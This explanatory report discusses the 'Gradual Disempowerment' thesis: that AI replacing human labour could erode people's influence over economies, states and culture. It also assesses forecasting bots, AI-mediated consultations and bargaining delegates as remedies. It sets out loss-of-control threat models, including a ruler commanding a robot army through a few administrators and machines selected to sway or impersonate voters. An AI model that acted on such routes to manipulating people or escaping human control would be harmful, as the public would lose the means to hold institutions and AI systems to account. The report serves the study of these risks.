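# Gradual Disempowerment and the limits of epistemic and deliberative tools

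## Why do the authors think economies, states and culture could stop serving people?

Gradual disempowerment is a way people could lose control of their societies to artificial intelligence (AI) without any AI system seizing power. Firms, governments and audiences would replace people with AI one task at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed, until people had little say over the economy, the state or culture. It is studied as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Most research on existential risk from AI has focused instead on people misusing AI, for instance to make biological weapons, or on an AI system with the wrong goals making a sudden bid for power.

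The argument in its present form comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 preprint by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues. Kulveit, of the ACS research group at Charles University in Prague, and Douglas, of Telic Research, contributed equally. Nora Ammann was at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, and also belonged to the ACS group. Deger Turan was at the AI Objectives Institute and at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, so at least one author had a professional stake in better forecasts. David Krueger was at the AI institute Mila and the University of Montreal, and David Duvenaud was at the University of Toronto.

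A second version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), came out in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It states the thesis in its title and lightly rewords the abstract. As a position paper, it argues for a view and need not report new results. The preprint contains no new data, and its argument combines evidence from economics, political science and the study of cultural evolution.

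### The six claims

Researchers mostly use "alignment" for whether an AI system does what people want. The authors also apply the word to whole societies. An economy, a state or a culture is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, individually or collectively. The authors do not claim that present societies are just or satisfy everyone.

The authors attribute this societal alignment to explicit control and implicit alignment. People exercise explicit control when they deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking, boycotting a company or campaigning against a law. Implicit alignment doesn't require anyone to intend it. An employer who needs workers has to pay them, and they become customers whose wishes other firms try to meet. A government that needs literate workers builds schools. The authors think implicit alignment accounts for most of the effect, and that people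 overlook it "because we have never seen its absence".

The argument then runs through six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Explicit control and implicit alignment are what keep them that way.
3. If these systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
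4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps in the end unable to keep themselves alive.

Gradual Disempowerment's argument rests mostly on the idea that economies, states and culture serve people because they depend on people. Even explicit control over these systems relies on that dependence more than it seems to. A strike is a deliberate act, for example, but it works only if the employer can't easily do without the strikers. People have leverage when their refusal would hurt those who hold power, and AI could remove that leverage while leaving the right to strike intact.

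Some of the claims are also easier to check than others. Historians can document that states have needed taxpayers and soldiers, but nobody can observe what a state does once it needs neither, so the authors have to reason from cases that only partly match.

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues start with the United States, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and pay for labour about 60%, a share they describe as stable for over a century. On these numbers, the economy is mainly people producing things for other people. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas, most of them acting out of self-interest, get a cup of coffee to a customer who can pay for it mainly because the customer also does useful work.

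Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing and arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. A calculator still needed someone who knew which sum to do. The authors expect AI to take on that judgement as well, and they call this "worker-replacing technological change", a term from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. If AI does the work, households no longer get most of their money from wages. With less to spend, people have less effect on what firms produce. Unions lose leverage because employers can use AI instead, and machines can do the jobs that people now refuse for moral reasons.

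Firms could replace people with AI even if nobody wanted people out of the economy, mostly because firms that hold back lose business. A company that keeps people in charge of investment or supply decisions will be slower and, eventually, worse at them than a rival that does not. Training a human expert takes years, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, and investors will prefer the business that can grow that way. Employers of people must also deal with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for AI. Once a job looks likely to disappear, students and employers stop investing in the skills for it, which makes the workers easier to replace.

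The competitive pressures are familiar, but how far they will go is conjecture. The argument holds only if AI becomes better than people at nearly all useful work, including any new work that appears.

The stable 60% figure also calls for some caution, because another official series, which covers the nonfarm business sector, has moved a good deal. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reported a fall from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported a further fall to 52.8% in the next quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and quoted the economist Gregory Daco's view that the productivity gains behind the change largely predate the AI boom. The two series measure different things, so the gap between their figures isn't meaningful, but labour's share can evidently fall a long way for reasons that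 have little to do with AI.

A more direct sign of what employers are doing comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. According to a summary of the findings by Irwin and Brown (2026), *1m+ missing jobs*, the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The jobs are missing because employers never hired the workers, not because they laid them off. This pattern of many small, undramatic decisions resembles the process that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

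It is still weak evidence for their thesis. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on where the trend line starts. The November report used a trend from 2005. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon extended the growth of 2015 to 2019 and got a shortfall of roughly 3 million jobs, apparently for a somewhat wider set of industries.

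Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, because employment and wages can mislead as measures of people's influence. In their simplified model, which draws on work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while as automation spreads and collapse only shortly before it is complete. If the model is right, good wage figures are little reason for reassurance.

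### The state

The argument about states draws most heavily on history. Governments have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and administrative labour, and the authors agree with the historical sociologist Charles Tilly that this dependence pushed states to become more inclusive. A country that needed skilled workers and a willing army had reason to offer schooling and political rights. The authors cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where such investment helped bring about democracy two generations later. But states that depend on their citizens don't always act out of kindness. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom the authors cite on schooling, traces much early state education to rulers who wanted obedience after internal conflict.

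The authors' argument about taxes has a real precedent in rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to keep the elite and the army loyal. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, taxes on AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue. The government would then lose less by neglecting its people's skills or cutting back their rights.

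The precedent of oil-funded rentier states supports the direction of the argument, that governments can become more independent of citizens when their money comes from elsewhere. Gradual Disempowerment does not estimate the size of the effect. A rentier state still needs people as police, soldiers and clerks, so it has lost only part of the dependence that AI might end. A state that lost all of it could be much worse than the oil states, but no such state has existed.

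Governments also depend on people to enforce their rule. No government can mistreat its soldiers and police, or the families they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders, and the population can revolt. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could weaken all of these checks, and a government able to predict unrest might stop a protest before it put pressure on anyone. Digital surveillance by governments is well documented, but a security force that needs hardly any people is a projection.

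Law also depends on people, since legislators write it and judges and officials apply it with some discretion. Lawyers already use AI to draft contracts and analyse documents, and the authors think AI could come to draft statutes and decide cases. People would then have less discretion, and the law could become so complicated that citizens would need another AI system to deal with it.

Governments have their own reasons to replace people with AI. A country that keeps people in defence and administration may fall behind a rival that does not. AI officials would be cheaper and more consistent, and if the government can control them, they will not take bribes, build up a following of their own or object on grounds of conscience. Rulers would like having officials who do not object, but citizens would lose a check on the government. Elections could continue throughout. The authors imagine politicians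 who formally make the decisions but turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

### Culture

The authors use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices, values, art and media, and they treat it as an evolutionary process in which ideas and customs compete and some spread better than others. Many spread because they help the people who hold them, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do. Others spread like parasites, by exploiting human weaknesses.

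Both sorts have needed people to carry them, which limited the harm they could do. A belief that ruined its believers had fewer people left to spread it, and a community that adopted badly destructive customs tended to lose out to its neighbours. This limit was loose, and the authors acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to murder, suicide and genocide. Researchers also dispute how strongly competition between groups has shaped culture. Still, an idea hostile to human life itself could not last long, because it needed living people to spread it.

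AI could take over much of the role people play in spreading culture. Once AI systems write, recommend and also consume a large part of what circulates, an idea can spread because machines reproduce it easily, regardless of how it affects people. The authors also worry that AI could produce and test new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them. Societies have learned to cope with spam, online radicalisation and addictive games, but only slowly. People still have good reasons to welcome AI into their lives, since it offers patience, affection and tutoring that other people often can't.

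The evidence for culture is thinner than for states. The authors' main example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. AI systems from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The authors call the actual harm small. The case shows that machines can easily reproduce a cultural pattern, but people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, so it is not yet an example of culture that can spread without people.

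### How trouble in one system reaches the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence economies, states and culture have on one another can harm people as well as protect them. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry also spent decades using its money to shape public policy and attitudes. States have used their control over information to justify seizing property, and cultural movements have provided excuses for legal discrimination.

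Companies that replace workers with AI might grow richer and spend some of the money on lobbying and on persuading the public. Friendlier rules and attitudes would then let them replace more workers, which would make them richer again and repeat the loop. Companies that invest heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites. Using one system to correct another can also cause problems, because it makes people depend more heavily on the system doing the correcting, which the authors call shifted burdens.

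Economies, states and culture could stop serving people simply because companies, governments and individuals follow their ordinary interests, without any conspiracy or scheming AI. AI companies resist regulation that would cut their profits, states race one another in research, and some people who have romantic relationships with chatbots argue against the stigma attached to those relationships.

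The historical examples show that influence between systems can do harm, but not that harm usually prevails. In the same history, governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and outlawed discrimination. *Gradual Disempowerment* bases its prediction that misalignment will spread by default on its account of the incentives, in which money, security and convenience all push towards more AI at the same time. That prediction would be harder to defend for a society in which one of the three systems kept serving people.

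### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, one of two outcomes the authors distinguish, people may live well, even better than today, while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, but people receive income from investments or the state. Crime is low and public services run smoothly, but citizens have little effect on what the government does. The authors compare the cultural outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but marginal within the states around them. The problem would not show up in ordinary statistics, since GDP could grow fast while more and more of it went to activities that serve no human purpose. Whether this counts as a catastrophe is partly a question of values. The authors think it does, because humanity would have lost the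 ability to choose what its resources are used for.

Absolute disempowerment means people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even though the economy is richer than ever. Suppliers might stop maintaining the infrastructure people need to survive because other work is more profitable. The state might treat its citizens as a security risk. The authors liken people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

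The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the most speculative part of the argument. It assumes that people with a small and shrinking share of wealth would lose even the modest amount they need, and that they could not reverse course because they would already have lost the means to do so, such as votes that count, effective strikes and soldiers who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues speak of a "substantial risk" but give no probability of their own. They do quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in human extinction, with the handover most likely between 2030 and 2040. That figure is one person's judgement, and neither it nor the phrase "substantial risk" comes from a testable model.

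## Why do they think better reasoning and deliberation would not be enough?

Kulveit and colleagues do want people to reason and decide better. They sort possible responses into four categories near the end of *Gradual Disempowerment*: measuring how much influence people still have, keeping AI from gaining too much of it, strengthening human influence, and aligning society as a whole. Most tools for reasoning and deliberation fall under strengthening human influence.

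### What the authors recommend

To strengthen human influence, *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes. It proposes requiring AI systems to produce output that people can understand, so that a citizen could still follow a law or a scientific result. It says AI delegates, systems that argue or bargain for a particular person, should represent that person faithfully while keeping up with other machines. It also recommends tools that help large groups cooperate and bargain, and better forecasting, such as through conditional prediction markets.

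In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. If the contract sells for 30 cents, traders put the chance at about 30%. A conditional market ties the bet to a decision. Suppose a parliament is considering a tax on AI profits. In one market, traders bet on whether unemployment will exceed 10% in three years if the tax passes. In a second, they bet on the same question if it fails. After the vote, the market for the outcome that didn't happen cancels its trades and returns the money. If the contracts sold for 30 cents with the tax and 45 cents without it before the vote, traders thought high unemployment was less likely with the tax. The tax may not be the reason, since parliament might be more willing to pass it when the economy is strong. But legislators would at least have a forecast for each option before choosing.

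The other categories also have problems. To keep AI from gaining too much influence, governments could require human oversight of important decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, or tax the revenue they generate. Such rules give up some of the value AI could produce, so firms and states have a reason to get round them. Douglas, writing on his own in May 2025, called such red tape "basically doomed in the long term", though crucial in the short term. Aligning society as a whole is mostly a research agenda. The joint paper says that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and makes no exception for its own proposals.

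"Gradual Disempowerment" also warns that making it easier for people to influence these systems is not enough. For example, using direct democracy for many more decisions would give citizens more control over the state, but the results would not necessarily be good for them.

Gradual Disempowerment makes this point briefly and does not argue separately against forecasting or deliberation. A fuller case has to draw on the paper's account of why institutions serve people, its discussion of shifted burdens, and individual authors' later statements.

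### Agreement without leverage

Gradual Disempowerment claims that institutions serve people largely because they need them. This implies one reason better tools would not be enough, although the paper never presents it as an objection to them. Workers might learn from an accurate forecast that their employer will replace them within five years, and a well-run assembly might establish that nearly all of them want the employer to stop. Neither would give them anything the employer needs. If machines can already do the work, even a unanimous and perfectly informed strike won't stop production.

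Duvenaud came close to this argument in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. His example was the end of Canada's COVID-19 lockdowns. He thinks that public health officials would have preferred longer lockdowns, but that the government needed people back at work. Governments also had other reasons to lift restrictions, including public anger.

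In an example invented for this report, citizens want a concession that would cost the state 10% of its revenue, and they can threaten to stop working and paying taxes. Their pressure is the percentage of state revenue they could withhold, multiplied by how well they coordinate, on a scale from 0 (nobody acts) to 1 (everybody does). The state gives in if the pressure is greater than 10, because refusing would then cost more than conceding.

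| Situation | Revenue citizens could withhold | Coordination | Pressure | The state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before automation | 60% | 0.3 | 18 | concedes |
| Partway through, with better tools | 30% | 0.9 | 27 | concedes |
| After automation, with the same tools | 3% | 0.9 | 2.7 | refuses |
| After automation, with perfect coordination | 3% | 1.0 | 3 | refuses |

Coordination triples between the first row and the third, but pressure still falls from 18 to 2.7. Once citizens can withhold less than 10% of revenue, no amount of coordination is enough. In the second row, citizens have lost half their leverage but coordinate three times as well, which leaves them in a stronger position than when they started. The argument therefore implies that deliberative tools can help by multiplying leverage, and that they are most useful while people still have some.

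The example also assumes that the concession keeps costing the same share of revenue. If AI made the state's revenue ten times larger, a concession of the same absolute size would cost 1% of revenue, and a pressure of 2.7 would be enough to win it. People might therefore need very little leverage to get a fixed standard of living, but they would need more to get a constant share of a growing economy. This is roughly the difference between absolute and relative disempowerment, and the leverage argument is more convincing for the relative kind. Duvenaud expects the comfortable period to end when people and machines start competing for something scarce, such as land or energy, because supporting people would then become expensive again.

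Better knowledge may not even improve coordination much. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud called advice from AI systems that are loyal to their users "the biggest reason for hope". Such systems could forecast what would be good for people and advise them how to vote. He then pointed out that people often see a bad outcome coming and still fail to prevent it, citing the approach of the First World War and the way companies grow more bureaucratic with age. Similarly, viewers of online video regret the time they spend on clickbait and its makers know what they are doing, but makers who switch to long educational videos lose their audience. Giving viewers and makers loyal AI advisers would not change this incentive.

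Forecasts can still help with some coordination problems, and Duvenaud agrees. A politician who wants to pass a policy that requires sacrifices would find it easier if all sides trusted the same AI forecasters and those forecasters predicted disaster without it. That would help where leaders hold back because they disagree about the facts. It would help much less when two rival governments agree on the danger but don't trust each other to stop.

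Leverage limits bargaining tools more directly. Douglas thinks that AI delegates capable of efficient "Coasian bargaining" would greatly weaken many, but not all, of the dangers from AI. The term comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone's rights are clear, people can negotiate an outcome that captures all the possible gains from trade. But how those gains are split depends on what each side has to bargain with. A delegate could get its owner a better price for land or shares, but it could not get much for labour that nobody wants to buy.

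Protest can fail even in a state that still needs its people. A commenter on one of Kulveit's essays gave the example of Belarus, where crowds protested after Alexander Lukashenko was declared the winner of an election. In the commenter's view, the protests had no effect on the rulers because the protesters had no bargaining power. Belarus had not automated its workforce or its police, so the example isn't evidence of what automation would do, but it shows that many people can agree, and act on their agreement, without getting what they want.

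Good coordination without leverage might even make things worse. Duvenaud expects many people without jobs to become something like full-time activists, with AI to help them organise. A government could find this intolerable and restrict protest, and it would no longer need people to move about freely for work. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, questioned how the same people could lose political power while becoming better at making trouble. Duvenaud answered that their effectiveness would provoke the crackdown. That is possible, but a government can also buy off effective protesters, especially if it has become very rich.

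### Who shapes what people want?

The leverage argument assumes that people know what they want and lack only the power to get it. Douglas's post of May 2025 questions whether they know what they want. He wrote that institutions and culture largely shape what people want and vote for, and that people sometimes vote against their own long-term interests or for destructive changes in values. He thought it natural for people who worry that civilisation is escaping human control to look for solutions in stronger democracy or more power for individuals, but said this overlooks how their wants are shaped.

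Douglas therefore thinks that civilisation and people have to be aligned to each other. A healthy democracy has a constitution, elected representatives, law enforcement, and citizens who want those things. If the citizens stopped wanting them, a system that carried out their wishes more quickly would only dismantle itself sooner. He acknowledges that aligning people to civilisation may sound like totalitarian brainwashing. He hopes for a "friendly Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's image of the state, that is neither too strong nor absent.

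This helps explain why direct democracy might not be enough. A referendum measures what voters want on the day, including whatever companies, governments and AI systems have encouraged them to want. The joint paper's chapter on culture supports the same worry, but this version of the mutual alignment idea is Douglas's.

Duvenaud gave a small example of preferences that nobody planned. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire the older GPT-4o. Many users had formed intense attachments to the old model, and they protested so loudly that the company kept it available. Duvenaud saw this as an early sign of how people might come to campaign for resources to go to AI systems, though he did not call it disempowerment, because the users got what they wanted. A better opinion survey would have measured the users' wishes accurately, but not whether the attachment was good for them.

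Still, societies have always shaped their members' preferences through influences such as schools, religion and advertising. If that were enough to discredit a vote, every past vote would be discredited too. The objection also needs the claim that AI will weaken whatever has kept this shaping roughly compatible with human welfare, which leads back to the dependence argument. It also applies more to some tools than to others. A system that only adds up opinions would pass on any distortion in them, while one that helps people examine their reasons or notice manipulation might reduce it.

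Mutual alignment would require a theory that Douglas doesn't claim to have. He imagines an extension of game theory that could describe how groups and their members influence one another's values, and expects it to be very hard to develop. He thinks people will probably have to wait for AI systems close to human ability to work it out, but sees no harm in trying earlier.

### Fixing one system by relying on another

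The remaining reason comes from the joint paper's discussion of shifted burdens. If wages collapse, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would again give firms a reason to serve people. But people's livelihoods would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes, much as in a rentier state. Voters could respond by strengthening democracy so that the government had to keep paying. The state would then follow public opinion more closely, which would expose it to any drift in the culture that forms that opinion.

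Duvenaud added that payments from the state could change politics. People who can earn a living don't lose much when a neighbour earns more. But if everyone lives on a fixed pool of public money, one group's gain is another's loss, so each group has a reason to argue that other groups' ways of life deserve less support. He conceded that this conflict is not inevitable, because people could campaign together for a larger pool.

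In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Kulveit describes meeting the same difficulty in conversation. When he explains that automation could take away people's economic power, listeners reply that the state will redistribute the money. When he explains why the state might stop caring about its citizens, they answer that cultural values and democratic institutions will prevent it. When he raises the problem with culture, they suggest an economic or political solution. He calls this a shell game, after the street trick in which the pea is always under a different shell, and credits the phrase to an earlier post by TsviBT. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but together they make each system depend on another that is also losing its need for people.

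Kulveit finds the pattern especially common among specialists in one field. He writes that they have refined ways of analysing their own system, but that if several systems might fail together, gradual disempowerment usually undermines some of the assumptions they start from. The essay is a personal account, and Kulveit says his coauthors have not endorsed it, although some noticed similar patterns. His experience is evidence about how people argue, but it can't show that all three systems would fail.

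The most important question here is whether the economy, the state and culture would fail together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each has a 20% chance of ceasing to protect people. All three would fail together in fewer than 1% of cases if the failures were independent, but in 20% if a single cause produced them all. Kulveit argues that there is such a cause, because all three systems would come to rely less on people at the same time. But nobody has measured how closely the failures would be linked, and they could be anywhere between independent and fully linked. A reader who replied to the essay wanted detailed scenarios instead of more abstract argument, starting with what a state might look like in five years, which seems a fair request. Someone who says that the state will handle redistribution may be dodging the problem, or may have good reasons to expect it of a particular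 state.

AI delegates also shift the burden from people's own bargaining power to whoever builds and controls the delegates. Responding to the hope that future AI will solve the whole problem, Kulveit writes that on the current path your AI is not "a faithful representative of you, personally, run in your garage". A powerful company or a government will probably have made it, and how it was made will have influenced whose interests it serves. This is in tension with Douglas's guess that people may need AI to work out how to align civilisation. The two positions are compatible only if the AI that helps is trustworthy before people have worked out how to align civilisation.

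Duvenaud suspects that government officials would keep fully obedient AI systems for themselves and leave everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions". He pointed out that almost everyone agrees an AI system should refuse to help a terrorist build a bomb, but that it is less clear what a government would do about a system that could organise an extremely effective protest against it. An AI delegate that represents its owner well against a landlord could then be useless in a dispute with the state.

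### If elections and courts still bind the state

In the table of invented figures, citizens influence the government only by threatening its revenue. Elections give them another kind of influence, because people have the same vote however much tax they pay. If a government has to leave office when it loses an election, ministers can lose their jobs for refusing a popular demand, even if the refusal doesn't reduce revenue. A court that the government obeys can also order it to pay a pension to someone whose labour it does not need. In such a state, raising coordination from 0.3 to 0.9 could decide who governs, so deliberative tools would be worth having even after automation.

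Oil states show that this can happen in practice. Duvenaud contrasted Saudi Arabia, where the ruling family's dependants hold comfortable posts but have little room for political dissent, with Norway, where a strong democracy was able to commit to sharing the wealth. He vouched for that commitment only in the short and medium term. Norway was already a democracy when the oil money arrived. Like other oil states, though, it still needed workers and officials, so we can't tell from its example how institutions would cope with the end of human labour.

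It is hard to explain why the government would go on obeying. Douglas expects that arrangements such as property rights won't hold by default, though some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* take it for granted that they will. He complains that many existing models assume these arrangements survive without explaining what sustains them. People are part of what sustains them today. Duvenaud said that if somebody announces on the radio that they are the new president, citizens can call soldiers they know to find out whether it is true. With a robot army, a would-be ruler might need to control only the few people who have administrator access. A constitution could divide that access among several institutions, but somebody would have to build the division into the machines before anyone tried to abuse the access.

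Even a government that respects elections may leave voters without a real choice. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight and then abandon it because keeping it would put their country at a disadvantage. He remarked that nobody ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. Swiss voters did reject a constitutional ban on them in 1962, but most nuclear powers never asked their voters. Wiblin doubted that international rivalry would force leaders to take away their citizens' freedoms, particularly if those citizens were still wealthy and keen to defend their rights. Duvenaud agreed that leaders who saw the danger early enough might coordinate to avoid it.

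If votes still counted, they would also be worth manipulating. Duvenaud predicts "immense selection pressure" for machines that can change voters' minds or pass as people to gain votes of their own. Binding elections would therefore make tools for reasoning and deliberation more valuable, but also give anyone who wanted control of the state a stronger reason to corrupt those tools.

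## Can the tools improve before people lose their leverage?

If better tools multiply the leverage people have, they need to arrive while people still have some. An excellent forecasting system built in 2035 would help little if elections had stopped influencing governments in 2033. The tools have to work, enough people have to use them, and institutions have to change as a result, while voters, workers and courts can still hold institutions to those changes.

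Duvenaud made a similar point in his August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said society must "upgrade our sense making and governance and forecasting and coordination mechanisms" and make them much more reliable before people obviously add nothing of value and lose de facto power. He didn't say when that would happen. He doubted that the general aim is neglected, because nobody opposes better institutions. But he thinks people do neglect the design of institutions that use large language models, especially designs that take seriously how different the world could become.

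The four things on Duvenaud's list are improving at very different speeds, and forecasting has moved fastest.

### Forecasting

Metaculus, which Turan heads, regularly sets AI forecasting bots against professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots in the latest round by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points, which was statistically significant.

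The bots gained on the professionals unevenly. They trailed by 8.9 points at the end of 2024, by more than twice as much six months later, and by 1.25 points by spring 2026. Anyone extending the trend in mid-2025 would have concluded that the bots were falling behind. The best individual people are still ahead, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer round. Combining more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

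The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* provides similar evidence from a separate benchmark. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison is less direct than the one at Metaculus.

Typical questions in the spring Metaculus round were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. These questions have clear answers within months. A parliament worried about gradual disempowerment would need forecasts of what would happen years ahead under each policy it might choose. Duvenaud expects a shortage of these conditional forecasts, because traders will pay for predictions of prices but few people have a reason to pay for predictions about public policy.

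Duvenaud has been working on a way to test longer-range forecasts with Alec Radford, who helped create OpenAI's GPT models. They want to train a language model only on text written before, for example, 1930, have it predict newspaper headlines from 1940, and compare its predictions with the real ones. They could adjust the method until it worked on the past, then apply it to a model trained on text up to 2025 to forecast 2035. But misdated later text keeps getting into the historical training data, and even the choice of questions can give the answer away. For example, Duvenaud said that if a visitor from the future asked whether he was worried about Lithuania invading Canada, he would start to worry. In August 2025 the project consisted of a few people working with small models. Even if it succeeds, the method may do worse on a future that changes faster than the past did.

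Metaculus lists the February 2026 post that launched FutureEval, its programme for testing AI forecasters, under the username "deger", which is presumably Turan's. According to Duvenaud, Turan, Kulveit and others are also trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions that experts and superforecasters could answer to judge whether people are losing influence.

An index like that would help people judge how much time they have, but Duvenaud recognizes that the questions are hard to choose. A sharp fall in sexually transmitted diseases might mean that people had withdrawn into virtual reality, or that public health had improved. The human share of GDP seems like a better measure, but it would become ambiguous if hybrids of people and AI campaigned to count as human. He compares people to a turkey that takes each daily feeding as evidence that the farmer is on its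 side, when a farmer who was fattening it up would feed it too.

The forecasting results are good evidence that this kind of tool can improve before people lose their leverage. They provide almost no evidence about whether institutions will act on the forecasts, since a minister can ignore an accurate one.

### Consultations and what governments did with them

The best-known experiment in AI mediation tested the Habermas Machine, a system built by researchers at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write down their opinions on a political question. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains, one language model drafts possible group statements and a second predicts which ones people will endorse. Participants then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that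 the experiment ran in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents.

More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), which reviews the findings, notes that groups were also less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave minority views somewhat more weight than their share of the group. These are good results for a 2023 system, but the groups had no decision to make, so the experiment couldn't test whether their agreement would have influenced a government.

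People may also be slow to adopt such systems. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. They were reacting to a description and had not seen what an AI mediator produces, so they might change their minds after using one.

Whoever runs a consultation can influence its result. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) tested AI agents and prepared information material in a real municipal consultation. In the treatment group, 68% of participants endorsed the city's project, significantly more than in the control group, and their written comments to the city were also more positive. Better information may have answered their doubts. Over a third of participants asked one of the agents what the project would cost, which suggests the city had explained it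 badly. But a city could also use such a system to win approval for projects it had already chosen, and the endorsement rate alone would not show which had happened.

Bowling Green, Kentucky, held a much larger consultation in 2025. The published results, *We Asked. You answered*, report that 7,890 residents of the surrounding county gave 1,034,868 responses over 33 days, mostly votes on one another's ideas. About 5% of the county's population took part, averaging about 131 responses each. An AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted about 4,000 ideas into 12 topics, which would have taken staff a long time. The participants were volunteers, and no second town consulted its residents in the usual way for comparison.

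The results are harder to judge. Eight groups of local volunteers combined the residents' ideas with their own, and a consulting firm and a steering committee turned their reports into nine priorities. The BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) presented these to the county government in April 2026. One priority includes investment in the riverfront. The head of the county government had said in Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* that redeveloping the riverfront drew over 80% positive feedback, but local leaders might have wanted to do that anyway. The first priority is a coordinated story about the region, told with "oneness", while roads and housing come further down the list. All nine are recommendations that the county is free to drop.

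California seems to have come closer to changing decisions. More than 900 people affected by the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 used a state platform called Engaged California to discuss the recovery and weigh 19 policy options. Marino and Weinberg, in *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?*, write that the resulting plan is shaping decisions on burying utility lines, fire-resistant building standards and permits. A few months earlier, in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) described only a "developing" connection between public sentiment and government action. He suggested giving future participants a formal role, for example by using their recommendations as the basis for legislation. Weinberg supports the project, and neither article establishes what officials would have done without the platform.

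The state has since turned the platform to the effects of AI on work. According to Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* (2026), residents first describe what is happening in their jobs and industries, and a smaller representative group then deliberates live. This is close to what Duvenaud asked for, since people are discussing the loss of their economic role while most of them still have jobs and all citizens have votes. The findings should "help guide" policy, but officials remain free to do as they like. If the legislature had to vote on the group's recommendations, the exercise would be a much better test of whether deliberation can bind a government in time.

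### Delegates that bargain

Most people have little time for consultations, but AI delegates could act on their behalf. Suppose a company would gain $1 million a year by running a data centre's noisy cooling fans overnight, and each of 1,000 nearby households would accept the noise for $400 a year. That comes to $400,000, so a deal could leave everyone better off, with $600,000 to share. But if negotiating with each household costs $700 in time and legal fees, the total of $700,000 exceeds the gain and no deal is made.

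With delegates, the bargaining might go like this:

1. Each household's delegate asks its owner how much the noise matters and works out a minimum price.
2. The company's delegate makes offers to all the households at once.
3. The delegates agree on a payment and draw up a contract.
4. They monitor the noise and the payments, and complain if either side breaks the deal.

If all this costs $1 per household, $599,000 of the gain is left. This is the Coasean bargaining that Douglas has in mind. Who gets the money depends on who held the rights at the start. If residents have a right to quiet, the company must pay each of them at least $400. If the company has a right to make noise, residents would have to offer it $1 million to stop, which is more than the quiet is worth to them. The fans run in both cases, but the households get nothing in the second.

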